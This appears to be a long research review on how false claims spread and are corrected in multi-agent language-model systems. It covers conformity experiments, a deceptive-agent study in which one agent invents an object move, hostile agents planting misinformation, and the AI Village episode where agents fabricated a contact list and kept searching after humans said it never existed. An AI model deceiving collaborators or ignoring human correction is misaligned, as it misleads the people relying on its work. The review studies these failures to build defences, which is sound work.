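Adding an agent that disagrees may not reduce conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people in the 1950s, one ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When Soffer and colleagues gave the models such an ally, conformity hardly changed if the ally came from the same group as the majority. It rose to 21.4% if the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other group. Reid and colleagues list an appointed dissenter among the possible remedies for false consensus, but these results suggest testing it on the particular system first.

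In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, asking models to reason step by step reduced conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful answer changes only when all the peers were wrong. Prompting their models to reflect before the final answer made them less likely to change any answer, including a wrong one.

Longer discussion makes agents more likely to agree, but not necessarily on the right answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), between 94% and 99% of groups that began divided were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% when agents reconsidered their answers alone. The groups usually settled on the answer that already had a majority, whether or not it was right. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) examined debates that stopped as soon as all agents agreed, and found that the agreed answer was right in 67.9% to 94.9%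 of them, depending on the test.

Recording agents' votes before they confer preserves some of the information that discussion destroys. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) had seven language models from different providers judge 600 pieces of program code. Before the models saw one another's verdicts, they were unanimous on only 25% of the pieces, and on 16% a single changed vote could have reversed the result. One round of debate then erased the disagreement. The close cases are where an outside check, such as running the code, can change the outcome, but a system that stores only the votes after debate can't identify them.

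Reid and colleagues recommend combining blind voting with a varied speaking order. Neither helps if every agent has read the same false document before the first vote.

### When one agent holds the key evidence

Every agent in the MINT debates could see the whole question, but in many working systems each agent has only part of the evidence. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 short stories in which five characters move an object around. Each of five agents received only what one character had seen. No agent was told about every move, but together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up.

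In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry, moves to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and finally back to the pantry. Only Hannah and Lucas see the last move. In the honest version, both report it. In the deceptive version, the researchers instruct Hannah's agent to mislead the group, and it also reports a move back to the bottle that never happened.

Yan and colleagues ran every story in both versions with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. After three rounds of discussion, at least three of the four other agents chose the true location in 72.5% of honest runs and 14.17% of deceptive ones. About half of the failed deceptive runs ended in agreement on the false location, and the rest ended in no agreement or a majority for "unknown". Grok did best of the three models when all agents were honest and worst when one was not, so a good score in honest tests did not predict resistance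 to deception.

The three agents that had not seen the last move referred to the true and the false report about equally often, but 70.7% of their statements endorsed the false one and 25.4% the true one. Accepting the false report was sometimes reasonable. Lucas's report that the turnip went to the pantry is compatible with Hannah's claim that somebody later moved it to the bottle, so an agent that trusts both will conclude that it is in the bottle. Invented later moves like this one did the most damage. The group recovered more often when the deceptive agent only misdated an older report.

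False testimony also misled the group when the agent that gave it was absent from the discussion. In a further experiment with GPT-5.5, the key witness left a message and withdrew before the discussion began. When the message contained no information, the other four agents still found the truth in 93 of 120 stories, so they could usually manage without the witness. When it contained false testimony, they found the truth in only 37, almost as poor a result as when the deceptive agent stayed to argue.

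Honest agents kept the false claim circulating by repeating it. When the deceptive agent stayed, 83% of agents that at first cited only the true report had taken up the false one by the next round, while 38% moved in the other direction. By the last round, the false report had passed through an average of 2.66 links to reach agents that cited only that report, compared with 1.33 for the true one. An agent at the end of such a chain is responding to honest agents, so removing the original source no longer changes what it reads.

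The researchers also added three observers with no evidence of their own. When the observers took part in the discussion, majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but majorities for the true one fell too. The observers made groups more cautious rather than more accurate. This caution can still be worthwhile in high-stakes use if undecided cases go to a person who can investigate.

This was a harsh test because the deceptive agent knew the truth and worked against it, unlike an agent that makes an ordinary error. The models also used little or no step-by-step reasoning, and more might have helped them.

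### The list that never existed

A false claim can persist among agents even when none of them intends to deceive. In AI Village, four agents spent four days searching for a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. The agents had set out in spring 2025 to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in San Francisco. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's model o3 invented the list and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and named the empty file "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

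Human visitors repeatedly told the agents during the search that the list had never existed, but the agents kept looking. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk. According to AI Digest's timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 also reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there, though the timeline is machine-written and warns of possible inaccuracies. Reid and colleagues estimate that the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time. The event still went ahead, and 23 people came.

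An organiser later told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated lost sign-ups and that all of them had then recorded these in memory. This helps explain why correction was so hard, since a person's chat message contradicted a file, other agents' messages and each agent's own notes. The agents ran on models from several companies, so mixing models did not prevent the problem. One episode with 2025 models can't show how often this happens, but it shows that an agent can mistake a trace of its own group's activity for outside confirmation.

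Memory makes false information more likely to spread because agents that run for a long time have to summarise what they have done. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, which draws on AI Village, describes how an agent can check a doubtful claim against its action logs within one session, but after enough summaries only the conclusion is left, and the next agent takes it as given. False information can also spread through search. In the simulated networks of *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), an honest agent that accepts a fabricated claim can publish an article supporting it, which may then appear in another agent's search results.

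The natural defence is to record where information comes from. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling shared files with who created them and on what evidence, and telling agents to give verified material more weight. Such a label would have shown that Sonnet created the empty file and had no evidence for it.

A related idea is to make agents give grounds for every claim. When *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) tested this rule, the share of agents that agreed with an answer but offered no reasoning fell from 5.0% to 0.3%. But records and stated grounds can only show that five messages go back to one source, not whether that source is right. In the turnip story, a perfect record would lead back to Hannah and Lucas, and the agents would still have to decide which of them to believe.

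### Correcting a claim after it has spread

Few tests examine how hard it is to correct an agent's false belief. Reid and colleagues point out that current conformity benchmarks measure how readily an agent switches to a wrong answer, not whether it keeps that answer after being corrected. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) partly addresses this gap by testing whether false beliefs formed under group influence are stored in an agent's long-term memory.

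One experiment suggests that repeated messages in an agent's context do much to sustain a false belief. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) studied agents scheduling a meeting while hostile agents falsely claimed that one participant was away all week. The researchers asked agents again in 220 cases where they had accepted the claim. With the complete conversation in context, the agents gave the false answer 58% of the time. When the researchers removed the messages that contributed most to the answer, this fell to 2%, and correct answers rose from 18% to 80%.

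Deleting messages may therefore work better than adding a correction beneath them, although the experiment didn't compare the two. In a second experiment, on dividing up tasks, the deletions disrupted good decisions as well as bad ones.

*Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) presents ARGUS, a defence that rewrites messages sent between agents. To test it, the researchers built MisinfoTask, which contains 108 realistic tasks with plausible false arguments. They planted these arguments in one agent's instructions, its tools or a database that all agents shared. Without a defence, the false arguments lowered the system's success rate from 87.47% to 67.70%.

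ARGUS adds a corrective agent, which starts on the links that connect the most agents by the shortest routes. It reads each message there sentence by sentence, compares the claims with its model's knowledge and rewrites those that conflict, adding an explanation meant to persuade the receiver. It also infers the goal of the false claims, and in the next round it moves to the links whose messages come closest to that goal. Most of the benefit of adding the agent disappeared when it did not move between rounds.

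The results are useful but modest. Averaged over the four models in the detailed results, success under attack rose from about 71% to 78%, still well below the level without an attack. Asking agents only to check their own information added less than two percentage points for any model. The paper also measured how far the final output served the false goal, on a scale from 0 to 10. This score fell by about 28% according to the abstract and about 38% according to the introduction; the detailed results support the lower figure. GPT-4o graded the outputs and was also one of the models tested.

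ARGUS has the same limitation as the one-sentence warning. Li and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts the model's existing knowledge, and they acknowledge that facts which change and come from outside sources need other defences. The corrective agent might object to a false claim about how insurance works, but it would miss the incorrect date of 21 March because only the customer's message shows that it is wrong.

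### What a test should report

To test a system for these failures, an assessor plants false claims of the kinds it is likely to meet, at known points, and follows what happens to them. The report on such a test should include:

- Accuracy with none, some and all of the agents misinformed, each beside its exposure-matched baseline.
- Injection success. If the first agent ignored the planted claim, a good final result says nothing about the rest of the system.
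- Adoption rates for true as well as false claims. A system in which agents ignore one another resists misinformation but can't pool evidence.
- Harmful and beneficial changes of answer, counted separately, since an average can hide both.
- Results for each position that the misinformed agent can occupy and for each decision rule in use.
- The share of runs that end in a right answer, in agreement on a wrong one and in no agreement. The last two have different costs if undecided cases go to a person.
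- Persistence, meaning the share of agents that still rely on the claim after its source has gone, and again after an explicit correction. The test should cover stored memory and shared files as well as the current conversation.
- The effect of every defence when the information is true, including how many correct messages it blocks or rewrites.

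## When does one agent's error become a failure of the whole system?

A seed error is the first faulty output from which later errors in a system follow, such as the wrong date in the food claim. At each handoff, the next agent may correct the error, pass it on unchanged (as the coverage agent did), or amplify it (as the weather agent did). An agent amplifies an error by spreading it to more agents or by drawing new false conclusions from it. A cascade occurs when agents accept a seed error as valid input and build on it in this way.

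### Measuring the effect of one error

To test whether an agent's error causes the whole system to fail, an assessor can run the same case twice with the same models, instructions and tools, planting an error in only one run, and compare the results. Finding an error in a single failed run doesn't prove that it caused the failure, because the system might have failed anyway.

In this invented example, an insurer plants a wrong date in 100 old claims:

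| | Right with the planted date | Wrong with the planted date |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 62 claims | 28 claims |
| Wrong without it | 3 claims | 7 claims |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 65% because 28 claims go from right to wrong and three go from wrong to right. For the 62 claims that are right both times, the insurer has to compare the messages at each handoff to learn whether an agent corrected the planted date or the date made no difference. It also needs a second run without the planted date, because language models sample their output, so some of the 31 changed results may be due to chance.

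Planted errors can even improve a system's average performance. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that planting errors in one agent's messages raised a debate system's score on a text-evaluation task by up to 12.1%.

### Errors that arise on their own

Two studies followed errors that agents made without any interference. Both suggest that later agents often repair them, although neither used paired runs.

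Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into individual claims, scored how poorly each claim was supported, and matched it with the closest claim in the next agent's answer. The next agent corrected or weakened a hallucinated claim in 54.6% of these transitions and amplified one in 7.3%. In another 15.2%, it deleted a claim or introduced an error into a correct one.

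In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last, on a scale where 0 is best. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the last agent's answers contained fewer unsupported claims but were no more accurate. The published averages for each model match those for each position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The lower hallucination score at the end may reflect which model came last rather than any benefit from a third agent.

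Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied a chain in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the task after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviews the result. Eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 673 multiple-choice questions. Barrak counted repairs, where an agent turned a wrong answer into a right one, and harms, where it did the reverse. Repair rates ranged from 1.3% to 10% and harm rates from 0.25% to 1.9%, depending on the model and role.

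These rates look low, but Barrak doesn't state whether they are shares of all questions or only of those the previous agent got wrong. The final scores suggest that later agents corrected many errors. On a set of exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong about 40% of the time as planner, but only 9% of final answers were wrong after Claude acted as executor and Gemini as critic.

Barrak concludes that most failures originate with the planner. The rule for assigning blame makes this conclusion more likely, because it attributes to the planner every question that all three agents got wrong. Some of those questions may have been too hard for any of the models. A tester could separate the two explanations by replacing a wrong plan with a correct one and checking whether the executor then succeeds.

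The same study reports large gains from structured handoffs, with accuracy on programming questions rising from 61% to 98% when Claude filled all three roles. However, most of this gain appeared before any handoff. Claude's first answer as planner was wrong in only 4% of cases, compared with 46% when it answered the same questions alone in the baseline test. How the first agent was prompted probably mattered more on these questions than the format of the messages.

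Unlike the agents in the food claim, each later agent in both studies had the advantage of receiving the original question and could answer it from scratch.

### A model of how an error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of an error with mathematics similar to that used for epidemics. They follow a single false claim through a network of agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, and rejecting the claim doesn't count. The model uses four quantities:

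- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the error in round t.
- β is the pass-on probability, the chance that an agent holding the error causes a given reader to adopt it in the next round.
- δ is the recovery rate, the chance that an agent holding the error drops it in a round.
- A is the network matrix. Its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it does not.

Agent j causes agent i to adopt the error with probability β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t), and fails to do so with probability 1 − β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t). If the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is the product of these terms. One minus that product is the probability that at least one succeeds. Adding the agents that already hold the error and keep it gives the full equation:

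sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t))]

While the error is still rare, nearly every agent can still catch it, and the chance that two neighbours pass it on in the same round is negligible. The bracket is then approximately β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. Writing s(t) for the list of all agents' probabilities and I for the identity matrix, the equation becomes:

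s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)·I + β·A]·s(t)

Each round multiplies the error by roughly the same factor, 1 − δ + βρ(A), so the error grows when βρ(A) > δ. Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the network's matrix A, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It measures how strongly the links reinforce whatever travels along them.

Suppose four agents all read one another and one of them holds an error. Every agent has three neighbours, so ρ(A) is 3. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to a fully connected network of five agents. With these values, after one round the agent with the initial error still holds it with probability 0.975, and each of the others has adopted it with probability 0.37. The average probability across the four agents is (0.975 + 3 × 0.37) / 4, or 0.52.

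| Round | Agent that started with the error | Each other agent | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The growth factor is 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 3 = 2.085, which gives the right result for the first round. Applying it again would give an impossible share of 1.09 in the second. The condition only shows whether an error starts to grow, so the full equation is needed to calculate how far it spreads, which is about 97% of agents in this case.

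Several simplifications limit what the model can predict. It treats three agents that repeat the same note as three independent chances to persuade a reader. It also lets errors spread between agents but not corrections, since δ stays the same however many neighbours know the truth. The fitted values come from an experiment in which the agents passed on a random codeword. The codeword was neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to reject it, and a low δ there is a poor guide to how readily they would drop a false claim. Fitting two parameters to a curve with only a few points is also a weak test of the equation.

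When the model was later fitted to runs with planted false instructions, recovery was again close to zero, but β ranged from 0.22 to 0.99 across frameworks. An assessor therefore can't reuse a β value from another system.

### Why the condition fails for a chain

In a chain without feedback, each agent reads only the output of the one before it. If the agents are numbered in order, every 1 in the matrix A lies below the diagonal. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries, which are all 0, so ρ(A) = 0. The condition βρ(A) > δ therefore fails for every value of β, and an error should fade.

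By the last round of Xie and colleagues' calibration, the codeword had reached 92% of the agents in a one-way chain of five, and the fitted β was 0.92. If each handoff passes on an error at that rate, an error that enters at the intake agent has a 78% chance (0.92³) of getting through the three handoffs to the payout agent.

The condition shows whether an error keeps growing as rounds repeat. In a chain, an error cannot return to an agent it has left, so nothing reinforces it. But an insurer's pipeline runs once per claim, and an error in that single pass can cause a valid claim to be rejected. The useful number for a chain is the product of the pass-on probabilities. If the weather agent also received the customer's form and passed on only 10% of wrong dates, the product would be 0.92 × 0.10 × 0.92, so about 8% of wrong dates would reach the payout agent.

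For networks with feedback, the condition has the opposite weakness, because almost every system meets it. With δ = 0.025 and four fully connected agents, the error dies out only if β is below 0.0083, which means that fewer than one in 120 transmission attempts succeeds. Xie and colleagues call their risk indicator a heuristic for early analysis and warn against treating it as a calibrated prediction.

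### Results in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then planted an error, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source moving, in six widely used frameworks, each set up with three or four agents. In MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL, every agent had adopted the error by the end of every run. In LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Some systems included agents assigned to review the work, but they did not stop the error from spreading.

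The results depend heavily on how the error entered the system. The researchers wrote the notice into the first agent's instructions, which agents normally have to follow. When they instead inserted a plain false claim as a message during the work, it rarely affected the final result. The worst case was MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems, where 46.7% of final results contained the error. The near-total cascades therefore show what can happen after the first agent accepts an error, but they overstate how often an ordinary false message would spread through a whole system.

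How far an error spread also depended on where it started. LangGraph and CrewAI were both arranged as a star, with a central agent that assigns work to the others. An error planted in the central agent spread completely in both. When the error started in a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

The researchers also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. They found that an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work had accumulated before an intervention at step 2, compared with 3.9 before one at step 6. Later interventions therefore have more to clean up, but this measure doesn't show that they fail more often.

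### Tracking where claims came from

To stop cascades, Xie and colleagues built software that intercepts every message between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It forwards claims that match the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. For the remaining claims, it either looks for outside evidence or forwards them labeled as uncertain. The record also stores who made each claim and which other claims it depends on, so an investigator can trace an error to its source.

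In tests with planted false messages, some worded to sound authoritative, 32% of final results were free of the error when each agent only reviewed its own output. With claim tracking, 89% to 94% of results were free of it, depending on how much the software checked.

| Defence | Final results free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
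| Tracking, fewest checks | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Tracking, checks at central agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Tracking, all uncertain claims checked | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, largely determine the cost. Checking all uncertain claims cost almost twice as much as checking only those from central agents and raised the share of usable results by two percentage points. The column for usable results matters because a defence can keep errors out by stopping the work. A competing method that screened whole messages kept the error out of 79% of final results, but only 11% were both free of the error and usable.

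Detecting errors helped very little without blocking them. When the researchers switched off blocking and rewriting but kept the checks, 3.1% of final results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% without any defence. Huang and colleagues added an inspector that corrected messages before they reached the next agent, and also told every agent to challenge the messages it received. Together, these measures recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost because of a faulty agent.

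Claim tracking still needs a trustworthy source to check claims against. Xie and colleagues checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base they had built themselves, so their results show how well the method can work when good evidence is available.

### Predicting the system from its agents

Testing every possible error in a complete system takes a lot of computation. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a method that measures how each agent responds to errors and calculates the system's response from those measurements.

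REPA starts from paired runs. A language model observer compares the two versions of each agent's input and output and scores how much they differ in factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task. REPA uses these scores to estimate, for each agent, how strongly changes in earlier outputs show up in its input and how strongly a changed input alters its output. The estimates are matrices because one kind of error can turn into another, as when an invented source leads the next agent to state a wrong fact.

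With a single type of error, the calculation is simple. Suppose three agents in a chain pass on 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 of any change they receive. A planted change of size 1 then produces a change of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 in the final output. If the error can also reach the end by another route, the method adds the result for that route. In the general case, with z as the planted change, the predicted change in the final output is:

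ŷ = C·(I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ)·M·B·z

B feeds the planted change into the agents' inputs, and M converts changed inputs into changed outputs. W carries a change across one handoff and through the next agent, so W² covers two handoffs, and so on up to L, the number of handoffs in the longest route. C selects the final output. If agents work in repeated rounds, REPA treats each turn as a separate step, which turns a loop into a longer one-way network. The sum therefore has a fixed number of terms, and the method works for chains, where the spectral condition fails.

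Yu and colleagues tested whether REPA could rank test conditions by how strongly the system responded to a planted error. They used six workflows with three Qwen models and questions from HotpotQA that require facts from several documents. The average rank correlation with the measured responses was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A direct regression that predicted the final change from the planted one, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of about 0.23 compared with 0.25.

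They also built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark with ten settings: seven subjects, such as photosynthesis and blockchain, and three existing sets of multi-step questions. Each setting has 100 questions for fitting the method, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Rank correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Accurate rankings did not guarantee accurate sizes, as the average error in size was 0.02 in a setting with a correlation of 0.93 but 0.39 in one with a correlation of 0.82.

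### Why REPA's score is not a failure probability

REPA's score for a system is the total change in its final outputs divided by a measure of the total change planted. A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that the system fails in 40% of cases. A planted error might lead an agent to rewrite a whole report without affecting its correct conclusion, which would give a high score. An error that changes only one word, from "pay" to "reject", would add little to the score but could cause a customer's valid claim to be rejected. A developer can use the score to compare designs, but needs failure counts to estimate reliability.

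The scores may also be unreliable. In a separate check, the observer agreed well with two stronger models about factual errors, less well about hallucination and poorly about the other two types. That check used a different scoring procedure from the prediction experiment, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't validate the experiment's scores. In the prediction experiment, the observer also received information about the planted errors, with instructions not to treat it as evidence.

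REPA was more clearly useful for deciding where to intervene. In one test, the researchers disabled an agent so that it produced only a placeholder. REPA identified the right agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method that picked the agent whose own output had changed most. A missing answer is easier to recognise than a subtle mistake, so these figures may not hold for errors such as a wrong date.

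In another test, the researchers retrieved documents relevant to each question and gave them to one agent chosen with REPA. Compared with no retrieval, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, while token use rose by 16%. This approach used 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving the same documents to every agent. It was four points more accurate with the largest model, two points less accurate with the smallest, and more than two points less accurate with the third. Because the questions contained no planted errors, the test shows that well-placed evidence improves ordinary answers, but not how much it would help stop a cascade.

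### Does the topology decide the outcome?

Huang and colleagues compared topologies most directly. They put one faulty agent in each of six systems and ran them on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. The systems were chains, flat groups whose agents talk to one another as equals, or hierarchies in which a judge or critic sees the others' work. Yu and colleagues instead varied how many agents received a planted error, giving it either to one agent or to all agents that shared an input.

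| Where the error starts | Study | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Central agent of a star | Xie and colleagues | Spread to all agents |
| Worker in a star | Xie and colleagues | Infection rate of 10% to 16% |
| Worker below a judge or critic | Huang and colleagues | Performance down 5.5% |
| One agent in a flat group | Huang and colleagues | Performance down 10.5% |
| One agent in a chain | Huang and colleagues | Performance down 23.7% |
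| Input of one agent, average of six workflows | Yu and colleagues | Accuracy down about 2 to 4 points |
| Input shared by the agents, average of six workflows | Yu and colleagues | Accuracy down 16 to 27 points |

The effect of an error depends on which agent makes it. Xie and colleagues appear to show that central agents make a system fragile, but they also found that workers' errors rarely spread in a star. Huang and colleagues found hierarchies the most resilient, but the faulty agent in their hierarchies was always a worker, never the judge or critic at the top. A central agent can contain the errors of the agents below it, but the structure provides no check on the central agent's own errors.

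The evidence on chains is harder to reconcile. Chains did worst in Huang and colleagues' comparison, but in the studies by Barrak and by Jamshidi and colleagues, they reduced errors as work passed from one agent to the next. A likely reason for the difference is how the agents divided the work. In Huang and colleagues' chains, the faulty agent wrote the program and the last agent tested it, so no agent produced a second solution. In the other two studies, every agent answered the whole question again.

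More links between agents could in principle spread either an error or its correction. Xie and colleagues' codeword reached 98% of agents in a fully connected group and 92% in a chain, but in Huang and colleagues' study, flat groups lost less performance than chains. The codeword experiment could only measure spread, because there was nothing to correct. In a real task, an extra link may also bring an agent the right answer.

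Topology is only part of the explanation, even for similar errors. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star topology, but when Xie and colleagues planted authoritative-sounding messages in them, the error appeared in 42% of final results in CrewAI and almost all in LangGraph. The task also matters. In Huang and colleagues' study, a faulty agent reduced performance by 22.6% in programming, where one wrong line can break a program, and by 4.7% in translation. Two of their six systems ran only programming tasks, and neither was a hierarchy, so the differences between structures may partly reflect the tasks. All their systems used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and newer models may correct more errors.

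Yu and colleagues' comparison is the most relevant to the food claim. An error in one agent's input did little damage when other agents had a correct version, but far more when they all had the false one. In the insurer's chain, every agent after intake relies on the same record, so giving the weather or payout agent the customer's original message would probably reduce the risk more than rearranging the agents would. None of these experiments tested that change directly.

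## How is reliability measured, and how many trials does a claim need?

An assessor estimates how often a system fails by running it on many cases and counting the failures. Most published figures are average completion rates on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. These averages are a poor guide to reliability in use because the benchmark's mix of tasks may differ from the mix the system will meet, and because a harmless failure counts the same as a fatal one. They also don't show whether the system fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones.

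Success rates can depend as much on test conditions as on the tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which web agents' success rates reached 40% to 50% on short tasks. The rates could fall below 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer interaction, even though the agents still had the information they needed.

### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. It measures these dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

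| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
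| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | The agent's own rating from 0 to 100 after each task, compared with the outcome |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | An LLM judge's reading of the full record |

The score for outcome consistency on one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1, because the metric measures repeatability, not correctness. A score estimated from five runs also overstates an erratic agent's consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, although its true score is 0.

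Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if its confidence ratings match how often it succeeds, and it discriminates if it gives lower ratings to the tasks it got wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence after every task and succeeds in 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a claims handler decide which cases to check.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline.

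Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily, but the average of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, discrimination did not noticeably improve.

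Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed, but their scores varied much more when the researchers reworded the request. The test design may partly explain the high scores for tool failures. In the published outline of the code, the test software makes 20% of calls fail but retries each failed call up to three times before passing the error on, so an error would reach the agent in only about 2% of calls.

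A model's measured accuracy and consistency depend on the tasks, as the *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 in Princeton's public *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows. GPT-5.5 was right 62.8% of the time on one of the two benchmarks, with a consistency score of 0.61, and 79.5% of the time on the other, with a consistency score of 0.84.

The group first released its paper in February 2026, and the final version corrects a mistake in the calculation of outcome consistency. The tests covered single agents. Most used settings that reduce random variation, so the same models may be less consistent in ordinary use. An assessor can apply the metrics to a multi-agent system by treating it as one unit, for example by sending the same food claim through all four agents five times.

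Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to err would be reliable. Among systems that do err, two with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to an operator. An insurer can send handwritten forms to a person if a system always fails on them, but it has no such rule to apply if the system fails on different claims each time.

### Success on every attempt

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains two common metrics for repeated attempts at the same task. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does. If a system succeeds in 90% of independent runs, the probability that eight runs all succeed (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

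Neither can be calculated from the average success rate alone. Suppose two claims systems are each right 90% of the time. System A has a 90% chance of being right on each claim, while System B is always right on 90% of claims and always wrong on the other 10%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The same claim eight times, all right (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| The same claim eight times, at least one right (pass@8) | Nearly 100% | 90% |
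| Eight different claims chosen at random, all right | 43% | 43% |

The useful metric depends on the job. Pass@k is relevant to programming because software can run several versions of a program against tests and keep one that passes. It has little value for the insurer, which usually can't tell which of eight recommendations is right.

Raising an observed success rate to the power k tends to overstate pass^k. If 18 of 20 runs succeed, this method gives a 43% chance that eight attempts all succeed. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of eight different runs from those 20 that contain no failure, which is 35%.

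An average can also hide declines on individual tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training. On 104 banking support tasks, its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those declines are probably due to chance, but a bank that relies on one of the 28 tasks would still need to check it.

### How many runs without a failure

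Suppose a system fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough runs that a clean record would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate really were p:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small, so n is about 3/p. Equivalently, zero failures in n runs give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the same bound by more than half.

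| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |

The 95% means that if the whole test were repeated many times, the calculated bound would be at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. It isn't the probability that the failure rate is below the bound from one particular test, which would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand.

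Even a good system can fail such a test. One that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000. Repeating the test after a failure weakens the evidence, because a system that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 64% chance of at least one clean series in 20 attempts. A developer who repairs the system has to restart the count from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

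### Repeats are not new cases

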